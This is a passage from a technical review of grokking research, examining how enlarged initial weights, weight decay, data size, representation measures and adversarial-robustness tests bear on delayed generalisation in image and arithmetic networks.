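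The control run used standard starting weights. Its test accuracy rose early and improved little after the network had fitted its training data. But the control also had no weight decay, so it differed from the main run in two ways. A run with α = 1 and γ = 1 would have shown whether the starting weights alone caused the delay. In a short appendix, Golechha repeated the IMDb experiment with the original settings and again saw delayed generalisation while the weight norm fell.

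With the full dataset, training and test error followed similar curves as the norm changed. The LSTM never fitted its training reviews while failing on new ones, whatever the norm, so Liu and colleagues conclude that their mechanism can't produce grokking in this case. Both errors rose at large norms. In principle the training error shouldn't rise, and they suspect it did because very large starting weights make optimisation difficult.

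### Molecules

The third dataset was QM9, a database of small molecules and their properties. The task was to predict a molecule's isotropic polarizability, which measures how easily an electric field shifts its electrons, averaged over all directions. Liu and colleagues trained a graph network on 200 molecules, using squared error as the loss. The network had two layers in which each atom's representation draws on those of its neighbours, followed by a linear readout. At α = 3, test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000. This delay did not occur with standard starting weights.

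This is the best controlled of the three comparisons, because neither run had weight decay and only α differed. The target is a number, and Liu and colleagues measured the delay in the loss, so it does not depend on an accuracy threshold or an arbitrary tolerance for counting a prediction as correct. With more molecules, training and test loss again followed similar curves as the norm changed, which they say rules out a delay.

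The result also fits the weight-norm formula worst, because the formula relies on weight decay. Liu and colleagues infer that some implicit regularisation was present but do not identify it. The solvable models suggest two other explanations that do not require weight decay. The network may have fitted its 200 molecules with nearly fixed features and changed those features later, or it may have been slow to correct errors along directions where the training molecules barely differ. A drop in test loss is compatible with both explanations.

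### Why digits do not grok by default

Liu and colleagues concede that enlarging the starting weights seems a bit artificial. Doing so also leaves open why networks with standard starting weights grok on arithmetic but not on MNIST. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to how much each task depends on learned representations. They argue that the quality of the representation determines whether a network guesses or gets everything right on arithmetic, but only whether its test accuracy is 95% or 100% on MNIST.

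To test this, they blended each raw image with an ideal version of it:

R = m R_raw + (1 − m) R_ideal.

In the ideal version, every pixel's value is the digit itself, so an image of a 2 becomes a square filled with 2s. The input is the raw image at m = 1 and fully reveals the digit at m = 0. For each combination of m and weight norm, they trained a network on all 60,000 images, holding the norm fixed. The training and test losses behaved alike, and neither changed much with m.

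In the corresponding map for addition, where m is the messiness of the embeddings, only the test loss depended strongly on m at large norms. A network can therefore fit the addition training data with bad embeddings and still fail on unseen sums. On MNIST, a network generalises fairly well from the raw pixels, so further training can improve it only a little.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison used the full MNIST training set, with which training and test error hardly differ anyway. The map of norm against data size shows that the two errors differ greatly for small training sets, so the amount of data could account for part of what the paper attributes to the representation. A comparison at 1,000 images would have been closer to the runs that grokked.

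The blended images also contain the label. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, then at m = 0.9 the blend adds 0.9 to every pixel in an image of a 9 and nothing to an image of a 0. The test images are blended the same way, so every blend except m = 1 makes the task easier. The flat test loss therefore mainly shows that a network does well on raw pixels when it has 60,000 images to learn from, which the run at m = 1 would have shown on its own.

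The meaning of m also differs between the two tasks. Training moves the embeddings in the addition network, so m can fall during a run, whereas MNIST images are fixed inputs whose m stays constant. The closer equivalent of the embeddings would be the network's hidden representation of the images, which this experiment did not vary.

The basic point holds despite these objections, because it depends only on standard networks classifying raw digits well. It also makes the induced delay harder to interpret. If generalising on MNIST requires little change of representation, then a network whose test accuracy stays low for tens of thousands of steps may already have good features that are obscured by its large starting weights.

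### Changing the output scale or the direction of the norm

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* changed only the output scale s in the MNIST recipe, keeping the enlarged starting weights. The delay shrank continuously as s fell and was gone at s = 0.0001, so a large starting norm is not enough to cause a delay. Kumar and colleagues take this as support for their view that large weights matter because they make the network lazy.

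At α = 9, the enlarged weights multiply the output of a three-layer network by about 729. Setting s = 0.0001 would then bring the output down to 7% of its standard size, more than offsetting the enlarged weights. Because Kumar and colleagues subtract the initial output, a smaller random function at the start can't explain the result. But if the run kept the original recipe's weight decay, the rescaled learning rate also made the weights decay faster at small s, which could shorten the delay without any change in features.

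Golechha left the starting weights and the output scale alone and reversed the movement of the norm. He added a term to the loss that rewards large weights:

L′ = L − δw²,  with δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Despite its small coefficient, the extra term can outweigh weight decay because Adam divides each gradient by its recent size plus a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. Once the gradient of the training loss has vanished, the extra term would make the weights grow by about 0.004% per step, while weight decay at γ = 0.01 shrinks them by 0.001%. In the experiment, the weight norm kept rising and the network still generalised late.

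This is good evidence that a falling norm is not necessary for the late rise on MNIST. Golechha also concludes that neither a large initial norm nor weight decay causes grokking. The experiment can't support his claim about the initial norm, because every run started from α = 8. He also found that dropout, switching off 30% of units at each step, removed the delay completely, as it had in the transformer of *Towards Understanding Grokking*. The paper's text describes training with cross-entropy, but its list of settings gives squared error. Squared error is more likely, since producing a delay with cross-entropy took a far larger α in *Omnigrok*.

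In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained the same kind of network on 1,000 images without weight decay for 10 million steps, a hundred times as long as the earlier runs. Training accuracy rose steeply at around step 100 and levelled off between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Test accuracy climbed quickly after about step 100,000 and peaked near step 1,000,000. The weight norm grew throughout, which confirms Golechha's result without the extra loss term.

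After the peak, test accuracy fell to about 50%, although training accuracy stayed perfect. If the run had stopped at step 1,000,000, it would have looked like ordinary grokking. In a control run with weight decay, test accuracy dipped slightly after its peak and then levelled off. So test accuracy on MNIST can improve late without weight decay, but keeping the improvement may require it.

### Deeper networks and uneven data

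Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, varied depth by training networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers of 400 units, using squared error, α = 8 and γ = 0.01. With 5,000 training images, deeper networks showed more pronounced grokking, although their training accuracy also rose later. With 7,000 images, the 4-layer network did not grok. In the two deeper networks, test accuracy first rose with training accuracy, then rose again after training accuracy had reached its maximum. The first rise was lower in the 12-layer network than in the 8-layer one.

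Fan and colleagues conclude that deep networks are more susceptible to grokking than shallow ones. But they used the same α for every network, and its effect on the output grows with depth. Ignoring biases, α = 8 multiplies the output by about 4,100 in a 4-layer network, 17 million in an 8-layer one and 69 billion in a 12-layer one. The deeper networks therefore started much further from standard conditions. A fairer comparison would have used α = 2 for the 12-layer network, which gives the same factor as α = 8 for the 4-layer one. Without such a comparison, the longer delays may be due to the larger outputs rather than to depth.

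Fan and colleagues also varied weight decay at two sizes of training set:

| Training images | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | did not generalise | grokking | two separate rises |
| 5,000 | generalised without a delay | grokking | two separate rises |

The first row follows the usual pattern, in which weak decay prevents or delays generalisation. In the second row, with 5,000 images, the weakest decay gave no delay and a stronger one did. A delay proportional to 1/γ should instead be longest when decay is weakest. This reversal, which the paper does not explain, suggests that the 1/γ relation on MNIST is limited to particular settings and not just to a particular range of γ.

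Fan and colleagues also dispute the role of the weight norm. When they trained networks of the same depth on different amounts of data, the norms followed almost the same smooth decline, but the accuracy curves differed. This shows that the norm alone does not determine when a network generalises. It is weaker evidence against *Omnigrok*, which already describes a range of suitable norms that widens with more data, so networks trained on different amounts of data would enter that range at different times even if their norms fell identically.

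In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) propose instead that grokking comes from a mismatch between the training and test distributions, and that small training sets matter because they create this mismatch. They built artificial data with four classes, each made up of two equally distant subclasses, and then removed most of the training examples of some subclasses. For instance, a training set of 2,000 might have 84 examples of one subclass in each class and 416 of the other.

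When a subclass was missing from the training set, test accuracy stayed on a plateau. With a few examples of it, even 1% of the usual share, the network generalised late. This also happened with training sets of 4,000 and 5,000 examples, although balanced samples of those sizes gave much less delay. In a second dataset, where the subclasses of a class lie close together, Carvalho and colleagues saw test accuracy rise late even when some subclasses were missing, presumably because the network could extend what it had learned from similar ones.

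The idea is attractive for natural images because photo collections usually contain rare variants of common things. But Carvalho and colleagues used α = 8 in all their reported experiments, so they have not shown that uneven data can cause a delay from ordinary starting weights. They suggest that weight decay eventually lets the rare examples influence the network. At their settings, η = 0.001 and γ = 0.0001, decoupled decay would need 10 million steps to shrink the weights by a factor of e, so this explanation seems unlikely unless the runs were extremely long. In the introduction, they also announce an MNIST experiment that undersamples clusters of similar-looking digits, but they report results only for the artificial data.

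Their definition of grokking adds the useful condition that test performance must stay high for much longer than it took to rise. Prakash and Martin's MNIST run would probably not meet it, because test accuracy took hundreds of thousands of steps to peak and then collapsed.

None of these image studies reports a delay from standard starting weights.

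## Measurements inside the networks

A network that learns slowly from 1,000 digits may take a long time to form useful representations in its hidden layers, or it may form them early but have a final layer that uses them poorly. An accuracy curve can't distinguish these cases, so researchers measure the representations and the final layer separately at many points during training.

### Linear probes

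Almost any classifier has the form

f(x) = Wφ(x),

where φ(x) is the representation of the input x just before the final layer and the matrix W is the readout. To judge φ on its own, one freezes the network at some point in training and fits a new readout to the frozen representations of the training examples. This new readout is a linear probe. If it does much better than the network on test examples, the representation is already good and the network's own readout is the problem. If both do badly, a better readout fitted to the same examples would not have helped much.

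In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues treat the probe as the best regularised readout. They fit it with AdamW for 200 steps, at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, and rely on the strong decay to prevent memorisation. But over 200 steps, this decay removes only 18% of the probe's random starting weights. The probe may therefore not be the best readout, and its accuracy may depend partly on how large the representations are. This matters on MNIST, where enlarging the network's starting weights also enlarges the representations.

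### Critical dimension

A probe needs only one boundary that works. The critical dimension measures how robust the separation between classes is. Take the representations of two classes, project them onto a random subspace of n dimensions, and check whether a flat boundary still separates them. If p(n) is the probability that it does, and the representations have N coordinates, then

N_crit = Σ [1 − p(n)],

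with n running from 1 to N. When p(n) rises sharply from 0 to 1, N_crit is about the value of n at which this happens. A lower value means that the classes are easier to separate.

Suppose two clouds of points have their centres at −2 and 2 on one axis, with a spread of 1 along it. The best boundary classifies 97.7% of the points correctly, whatever the spread in the perpendicular direction. When both clouds are projected onto a line at 45 degrees to the axis, accuracy is still 97.7% if the perpendicular spread is 0.1, but only 58% if it is 10. The wider clouds have a higher critical dimension, although their best boundary is equally accurate.

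Chou and colleagues compared classes two at a time, using 30 examples of each. The information theorist Thomas Cover showed that a flat boundary in 30 dimensions can separate 60 arbitrarily labeled points about half the time, so representations with no class structure should have a critical dimension of about 30. Chou and colleagues also repeated an earlier check on small networks that learned features to five different degrees. The critical dimension ranked all five correctly throughout training, while their test accuracies hardly differed.

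### Alignment between features and labels

The third measure, NTK-label alignment, uses the NTK of the readout weights alone. Because the output is linear in W, this kernel is φ(x) · φ(x′). The measure compares the kernel with a matrix that records which examples share a label. After centring and rescaling, the alignment is high when examples with the same label have similar representations and examples with different labels do not. Under idealised conditions, including a frozen representation and squared error, the alignment before rescaling is proportional to the initial rate at which a new readout's loss would fall.

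One can calculate the alignment separately for training and test examples. A higher value for the training examples shows directly that the hidden layers have sorted them by label better than the test examples. Chou and colleagues conclude from it that the readout is learning in a direction that favours the training examples, but W doesn't appear in the formula. One would expect the same difference if the hidden layers take part in memorising, so it does not identify the readout as the source of a delay.

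### Algorithmic tasks before the jump

Chou and colleagues trained multilayer networks and transformers on addition modulo 113, on permutations of five objects, and on sparse parity with three relevant bits out of 40. They defined the start of the jump in test accuracy as the point where it passed 5% of its eventual maximum, or 60% accuracy for parity. On a strict reading of the lazy-to-rich account, the critical dimension should stay near its initial value until that point.

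Instead, it began falling early in training. Depending on the task and network, 20 to 80% of its total fall on training examples came before the jump, compared with 5 to 50% on test examples. The features were therefore already changing, and they became more useful for unseen examples before this was visible in the accuracy.

These figures are weaker evidence that representations improve steadily throughout the wait. They include the time the networks took to fit their training data, so some of the improvement came before the wait began. At the low end of the range, 95% of the improvement on test examples came after the jump started, close to what the strict reading predicts.

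Other measurements on the same task change abruptly. In *How to Tame Grokking* (2026), the effective dimensionality of the representations in a network learning modular addition stayed high for most of training and fell sharply near the jump. The distances between neighbouring representations changed at about the same time, and both changes were largest in the deepest hidden layer. Classes can become easier to separate while the representations still spread over many directions, so whether the change looks gradual or sudden depends partly on the measurement.

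The difference between training and test alignment was usually largest after a network had fitted its training data but before it generalised, and then it shrank. It was much smaller in networks that generalised without a delay. This pattern is equally consistent with the readout fitting the training data too early and with the hidden layers memorising that data.

The representations also improved differently in the two architectures. In both the multilayer networks and the transformers, the cloud of points representing each class became smaller and lower-dimensional. In the multilayer networks, the centres of the clouds came to point in more similar directions, while the directions in which the clouds spread became less similar. The transformers showed the opposite of both trends. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether more similar directions of spread help or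 hinder separation of the classes, so the interpretation of the difference between the architectures is less certain than the difference itself.

Chou and colleagues found that, late in training, the representations of networks that had grokked supported related tasks better than those of networks that had generalised promptly. In one experiment, they froze networks trained on addition and fitted a probe to predict differences instead of sums. In another, they froze networks trained to combine permutations and tested them on a related task that used inverses. The networks that grokked had trained with different settings and amounts of data from those that generalised promptly, so the delay itself may not have caused the improvement.

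### Early kernel movement in image classifiers

Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024), in *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, followed the kernel and the representations of image classifiers that generalised late. As Chou and colleagues describe the method, the distance between the kernels K₁ and K₂ at two points in training is

1 − ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖),

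where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Multiplying a kernel by a constant doesn't change this distance, so growth or shrinkage alone does not register.

The kernel moved away from its initial state well before test accuracy rose, so these networks had left the lazy regime while they still generalised badly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that rich learning occurs before generalisation. However, a moving kernel shows only that features are changing, possibly in ways that help the network memorise its training images.

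The geometry of the representations, however, changed together with test accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found that manifold capacity, which is inversely proportional to the critical dimension, rose rapidly as the networks began to generalise. Networks that generalised without a delay showed no such sharp transition. So on images, better features may still end the delay, but the time at which a network leaves the lazy regime does not determine when it generalises.

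### The case against MNIST grokking

Chou and colleagues also examined the small-sample MNIST recipe, using a three-layer network with α = 6 and 1,000 training images. Before test accuracy rose, the gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for a linear probe, which suggests that the network's readout had overfitted. Probe accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose over the same period, so the representations were getting worse. Chou and colleagues attribute the delay to the combination of a badly fitted readout and deteriorating representations, and they classify the case as spurious grokking.

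The deterioration is the more important finding, because it distinguishes MNIST from the algorithmic tasks, where the critical dimension fell. It is also probably real. At α = 6, two hidden layers without biases make the initial representations 36 times larger than usual, which could distort the probe, but the critical dimension also indicates deterioration and doesn't depend on the representations' size.

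Deterioration may also explain the early kernel movement that Zheng and colleagues found. The features could first get worse as the network fits its training images, then improve when test accuracy rises. The two sets of results would then be consistent with the same sequence of events, but they would not support a readout-only explanation, because the representations would improve as test accuracy rose.

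Chou and colleagues call the case spurious partly because the network's final test accuracy was only about 80%, while a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier, can reach nearly 98% on what they describe as the same task. They don't give a source for this figure or say how many images the SVM trained on. Accuracy near 98% is typical of an SVM with a curved boundary that has trained on all 60,000 images. With 1,000 images, about 90% is more realistic. The network still did worse than it should have, but by roughly 10 percentage points rather than 18.

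Some of the remaining shortfall seems to come from the settings of this run. The four-layer network of Sakamoto and Sato reached 88% with the same number of images and even larger starting weights, so large starting weights do not always lead to low final accuracy on digits. Its weight decay was 50 times as strong as the 0.0002 in *Two Speeds of Learning*. Over the million steps of the run by Chou and colleagues, a decay of 0.0002 would by itself shrink the weights by only 18%, from six times their standard size to about five.

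The paper's rule for dating the jump is also a problem on MNIST. The threshold is 5% of the maximum accuracy, which is near 80%, so it is only 4%, and a network that guesses among ten digits already exceeds that. The paper makes an exception to the rule for sparse parity but not for MNIST, although its MNIST plot marks a period before the jump. The trends in the representations don't depend on exactly where this period ends, but any comparison of how much changed before and after the jump does.

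### What the control run changed

Chou and colleagues report that both the delay and the warning signs disappear under standard training. Their control run reduced α from 6 to 1, increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 images, and lasted 1,000 epochs instead of 200,000. Because the starting weights and the amount of data changed together, the run doesn't show which of them caused the representations to deteriorate.

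Two more runs would separate these causes, one with standard weights and 1,000 images, the other with enlarged weights and 10,000 images. The *Omnigrok* map of weight norm against data size separates their effects on accuracy, but Liu and colleagues did not measure the representations, so the map can't show whether large weights alone would make the features worse.

The paper's double descent experiment has a better control. Chou and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 0, 10 or 20% of the labels corrupted and kept the other settings the same. With corrupted labels, test accuracy fell and later recovered. During the fall, the critical dimension rose, and a probe scored higher on correct labels than the network did. Neither the double descent nor these signs appeared without corrupted labels, so one can attribute the fall in accuracy to the corruption.

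Even a perfect control would not show that the MNIST delay is spurious, because grokking on algorithmic tasks also disappears when the settings change. Chou and colleagues obtained a permutation network that generalised promptly by cutting the initial readout weights to a hundredth of their standard size and increasing the training share from 42% to 75% of the table. They don't infer that grokking on permutations is an artefact. The relevant difference from MNIST is that most of their algorithmic networks grokked from standard starting weights. An exception is the transformer that grokked on modular addition, which started with readout weights at twice the standard size.

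### Other measurements on digits

Two other studies of digits found that representations improved when test accuracy rose. Fan and colleagues attached a linear probe to every layer of a 12-layer network with α = 8. For all three training-set sizes they show, probe accuracy in every layer rose together with the network's test accuracy. If the readout alone had caused the delay, probes on the last hidden layer should have been accurate before test accuracy rose.

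They also measured the rank of each layer's representations, the number of independent directions the representations occupy. With the two smaller training sets, rank began to fall as test accuracy started to rise. With the largest, test accuracy rose in two stages. Rank increased during the first stage and decreased during the second, so lower rank is not a reliable sign of better generalisation.

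Sakamoto and Sato looked at where individual images lay relative to the readout's boundary between two digits. Soon after the network had fitted its training set, the average position of unseen images had moved towards the correct side, but the images were so scattered that many still fell on the wrong side. By step 100,000, the training images of each digit had contracted almost to a point, and the unseen ones were much less scattered. Sakamoto and Sato corrected their measure of spread for the overall size of the representations, so shrinking weights alone can't account for this contraction.

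The readout may still explain part of the delay. If the class averages were already moving to the correct side during the delay, the representations contained useful information that the network could not yet use reliably. A different boundary might have classified more of the scattered images correctly, but Sakamoto and Sato did not fit a probe to test this.

Depth may explain part of the disagreement about probes. In the 12-layer network, enlarged random weights affect 11 layers of the representation, so the hidden layers have much more to correct. In the three-layer network, they affect only two, and the readout is a larger part of the network. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also differ in weight decay. One test would be to fit the same probe to networks of 3, 4 and 12 layers while holding the enlargement of the output constant.

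The readout probably contributes to the delay on MNIST, but the only evidence that it is the main cause comes from one training recipe with very weak weight decay.

### Is the induced delay genuine grokking?

The induced experiments tested a mechanism, which is a good answer to the charge that they are spurious. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues created the conditions under which their weight-norm account predicts a delay, to see whether one appeared. They described the setup as "slightly non-standard" and the resulting grokking as relatively weak. On this view, the control run in *Two Speeds of Learning* confirms their prediction, since their account implies that restoring ordinary settings should remove the delay.

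Jeffares and van der Schaar describe grokking outside algorithmic data as synthetically produced. They argue that unusual cases like this have little practical importance in themselves but can stress-test general theories of deep learning and provide counterexamples to them. The MNIST recipe has already served this purpose, since Golechha's run with a rising weight norm is evidence against the mechanism the recipe was designed to test.

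This defence does not cover broader claims about how common grokking is. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu and colleagues presented their first MNIST run as a demonstration that grokking is "a more general phenomenon in machine learning". The run shows that the delay can occur on a standard benchmark, but it provides little evidence of how often the delay occurs when nobody is trying to produce it.

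Whether the MNIST delay counts as grokking also depends on the definition. If a long delay after fitting is enough, the MNIST runs qualify, whichever layers were responsible. Chou and colleagues also require the representations to improve during the delay. Gning and Dohmatob point out that delays with similar learning curves can have different causes, which seems the better way to describe the dispute. The late rise in accuracy on MNIST is real, but it may not have the same cause as the late rise on arithmetic.

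## Natural images under ordinary initialisation

The MNIST networks that generalised late had started from enlarged weights. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, argue that grokking doesn't require enlarged weights and is widespread in ordinary image classifiers. Their evidence concerns both the familiar late rise in test accuracy and what they call delayed robustness, a late rise in accuracy on adversarial examples. These are test images with small changes designed to make the network misclassify them.

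### Test accuracy and adversarial accuracy

Humayun and colleagues report delayed robustness on natural images, but not delayed test accuracy. They trained networks from standard starting weights on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. The networks generalised to ordinary test images long before they became robust. Test accuracy rose late only in a network trained on digits with starting weights eight times their usual size, and in a transformer trained on modular addition. Earlier papers had already reported grokking in both settings.

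The adversarial examples came from projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack starts from a test image, calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It repeats this process while keeping each pixel within a limit ε of its original value. Humayun and colleagues made new examples throughout training, with ε between 0.03 and 0.20. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.03 is about 8 of the usual 255 brightness levels.

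Their main example is ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with residual connections, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched its test accuracy by step 200,000. Those steps correspond to about 13 and 256 passes through the training set with batches of 64 images, or about 100 and 2,000 passes with batches of 512, which they also tried. Smaller convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet18 on Imagenette also became robust late. All these networks were trained with Adam and no weight decay.

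### Local complexity

To explain both delays, Humayun and colleagues look at how a ReLU network divides its input space. Each ReLU unit is off for some inputs and on for others, with a boundary between them. Within a region that no boundary crosses, the network is a linear function plus a constant. Local complexity measures how many boundaries pass close to a given image.

An exact count would take too long, so they approximate it. Around an image x they place the 50 points x ± r v_p, where v_1, …, v_25 are random perpendicular directions of length 1 and r is a small radius. They pass these points through the network and count the units that are on for some of them and off for others. For a unit in the first layer with weights u and bias b, this happens when

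|u · x + b| < r max_p |u · v_p|.

Multiplying u and b by the same factor doesn't change the result, so a fall in local complexity isn't simply a sign of shrinking weights.

Local complexity typically fell at the start of training, rose until the network had fitted its training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, the boundaries moved away from the images and gathered near the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes between classes. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration. In their experiments, it always began before the late rise in test accuracy or robustness. They say they don't fully understand why the network switches from gathering boundaries around its training images to moving them away.

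The measure covers a much smaller neighbourhood than the attack. For most networks r was 0.005, whereas changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values by 0.03 moves the image 0.03 × √3,072 ≈ 1.7, more than 300 times as far. Humayun and colleagues found similar trends with larger neighbourhoods, but a low count still doesn't guarantee robustness. A network can be linear around an image but so steep that a small change reverses its answer.

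Patel and Montúfar (2024) connect the two properties mathematically in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. They define local complexity as the average density of boundaries when the biases contain random noise, and total variation as the average steepness of the network's output around the data. They prove that local complexity sets an upper limit on total variation, apart from some error terms. The limit also depends on how strongly the later layers can amplify a change, so if that amplification grows, total variation can rise while local complexity falls. They acknowledge that the limit may not fully explain how the two quantities change during training.

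They also repeated the basic observation in a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, where local complexity and total variation fell late in training while robustness rose. This separate replication doesn't test the claim about ordinary initialisation, because the starting weights were twice the standard size, and it doesn't involve photographs.

### Batch normalisation and the word "always"

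Humayun and colleagues used standard starting weights but left out batch normalisation, which subtracts the average of each unit's input over the current batch and divides by the spread. Their architecture was therefore not standard because, as they note, modern, high-performing networks "nearly universally employ batch normalization". When they added it to the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, delayed robustness disappeared. They summarise the experiments more cautiously, saying that the effect doesn't occur or comes much later.

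They explain this by showing that subtracting the batch average puts each unit's boundary as close as possible to the images in the batch, measured by average squared distance. Normalisation thus works against region migration but doesn't rule it out, because the network also learns a shift for each unit that can move the boundary away again. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising and the boundaries showed no sign of migrating.

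The title is therefore broader than the results, which support only the claim that several image classifiers without batch normalisation become more resistant to PGD attacks long after their test accuracy has levelled off.

### Is delayed robustness a form of grokking?

Humayun and colleagues reasonably ask whether a network might grok on other samples when it doesn't on the test set. But if any late improvement on any set of inputs counts as grokking, it is hard to find a network that doesn't grok. Adversarial examples are also an unusual test set, because the attack makes new ones as the network changes.

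A more basic difference is that before grokking, a network fails only on unseen examples, whereas a network that lacks robustness may also fail on altered versions of its training images. If it does, it lacks stability under small changes rather than the ability to generalise to unseen data. Measuring adversarial accuracy on the training images throughout a run would help to distinguish the two problems.

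The two delays also respond differently to some changes in training. Humayun and colleagues report these effects on the time at which robustness appears:

| Change | Network and data | Robustness appears |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | earlier |
| Width from 16 to 64 filters | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | multilayer network, digits | earlier |
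| Randomly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | multilayer network, digits | later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | multilayer network, digits | later |

More training data shortens both delays. Stronger weight decay usually makes networks grok sooner on arithmetic, but here it delayed robustness. According to the paper, weight decay can speed up or delay region migration in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, depending on its strength. This is evidence that delayed robustness has a different cause from grokking driven by weight decay, though it is compatible with explanations in which weight decay plays no part.

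It seems better to keep "delayed robustness" as a separate term. It may share a mechanism with delayed generalisation, but observing it on CIFAR-10 is not evidence that test accuracy rises late there.

### Stronger attacks

PGD can fail to find an adversarial example even when one exists. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes gradient masking, in which a network's gradients don't help find the changes that would fool it. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports networks that kept 80–90% accuracy under a standard PGD attack even though other attacks could break them completely.

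Long training without weight decay makes this a concern. Under cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks as the correct output pulls further ahead of the others. The usual form of PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it can still work when the gradient is small, but not when it rounds to zero. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct output leads by about 17, its probability rounds to 1 and it no longer contributes to the gradient. At a lead of about 100, the whole gradient becomes zero and PGD can't update the image. Accuracy under PGD could therefore rise late in training just because the network had become very confident. It is unknown whether this happened in the runs of Humayun and colleagues.

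On photographs, the PGD attack took ten steps of 0.0156, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.156, less than the full perturbation allowed at ε = 0.16 or 0.20. At ε = 0.03 it reached the limit in two steps, so the search was coarse.

One can check for masking with attacks that don't rely on the same gradient. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives an example of a training method whose CIFAR-10 network resisted PGD but did much worse under three of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a widely used collection. One of those attacks, Square, uses no gradients. In the one comparison Humayun and colleagues made with AutoAttack, robustness to it also rose during delayed generalisation. This suggests that masking isn't the whole explanation, but a single comparison can't confirm the result for every network and dataset in their paper.

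The fall in total variation that Patel and Montúfar measured on digits is also evidence of a real change. They measured the steepness of the network's outputs before converting them to probabilities, so growing confidence alone would have raised total variation. But shrinking all the outputs would lower it without making the network more robust, so one would also need to know how much larger the correct output was than the others.

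In the closest test on photographs under a stronger attack, robustness declined as training continued, the opposite of the earlier result. *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all three from the 2024 paper, trained a convolutional network on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 36,000 steps, or 9,000 passes, with a weight decay of 0.001. It tested the network with AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, about half the smallest limit in the 2024 paper.

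This result shows that long training without batch normalisation is not enough to make an image classifier robust. It does not refute the earlier result, because this network was trained on far fewer images, with squared error loss, weight decay and no biases. Robustness might also have appeared later, since Humayun and colleagues had found on digits that less data delays it. One simple experiment is missing, a repeat of the original ResNet18 run with both PGD and Square applied at regular intervals.

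### Constraining the Jacobian

GrokAlign, the method the 2025 paper is named after, aims to produce robustness directly. A network's Jacobian at an image is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Walker and colleagues add the average size of the Jacobian on the training images to the loss, which penalises networks whose outputs change steeply with the input.

Their theory says what the Jacobian should then look like. Suppose that the network near x has no constant term, so that f(x) = Jx, and that the size of J has a fixed limit. Walker and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when every row of J is a multiple of the image:

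J = cxᵀ,

where c is a vector with one entry per class. They call such a network Jacobian-aligned. For squared error, the proof needs the limit to be tight enough to prevent a perfect fit. With a looser limit, many other matrices also give zero loss.

A second theorem concerns robustness. If J = cvᵀ for some vector v, adding e to the input x doesn't change the answer as long as v · (x + e) stays positive. The smallest change that can reverse the sign has length v · x / |v|, which is largest when v points in the same direction as x. Aligned matrices are therefore the most robust of this form. But the formula for the network holds only within one linear region, and the theorem doesn't set a minimum size for that region.

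In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the penalty increased alignment and improved robustness under AutoAttack, while the baseline with only weight decay stayed poorly aligned. This is good evidence that the penalty helps, but not that networks become robust this way without it. Walker and colleagues don't report a plateau and late rise in ordinary test accuracy for this baseline.

GrokAlign's faster grokking was measured on digit images, using networks with enlarged starting weights, which delay generalisation in the baseline. With cross-entropy, GrokAlign reached 85% test accuracy in about one-seventh as many steps as the baseline. With squared error, the improvement was only 1.7-fold. In a separate run, keeping the Jacobians large prevented generalisation.

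Walker and colleagues conclude that Jacobian alignment is the cause of grokking, but their own transformer experiment is a problem for this conclusion. On modular addition, GrokAlign made the transformer grok sooner only when they froze its embeddings. They suggest that GrokAlign's penalty favours a solution based on classifying inputs, whereas the network normally learns an algorithm. If so, alignment can't be the general cause, because the original examples of grokking don't need it.

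### A delay that ends when a penalty does

Han and colleagues obtained a late rise in ordinary test accuracy on photographs, but they had to hold it back first. They subtracted a multiple of relative flatness from the loss, so that training favoured solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss sharply. For one image the measure is

κ = |W|² (1 − Σ_c p_c²) |φ|²,

where W and φ are again the readout weights and the representation they act on, and p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. Despite its name, a high value means a sharp solution.

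Validation accuracy for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 rose sharply after the penalty was removed at epoch 200. A network that kept the penalty throughout stayed at about 60%, compared with a best value of about 78%. For a vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the corresponding figures were 38% and 43%. The paper describes these as settings where grokking doesn't typically occur, and the normally trained networks generalised without a long delay.

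This differs importantly from grokking because the improvement followed a change in the training procedure. Besides changing the penalty, Han and colleagues stopped rescaling φ to length 1 and applied standard regularisation to help the network recover.

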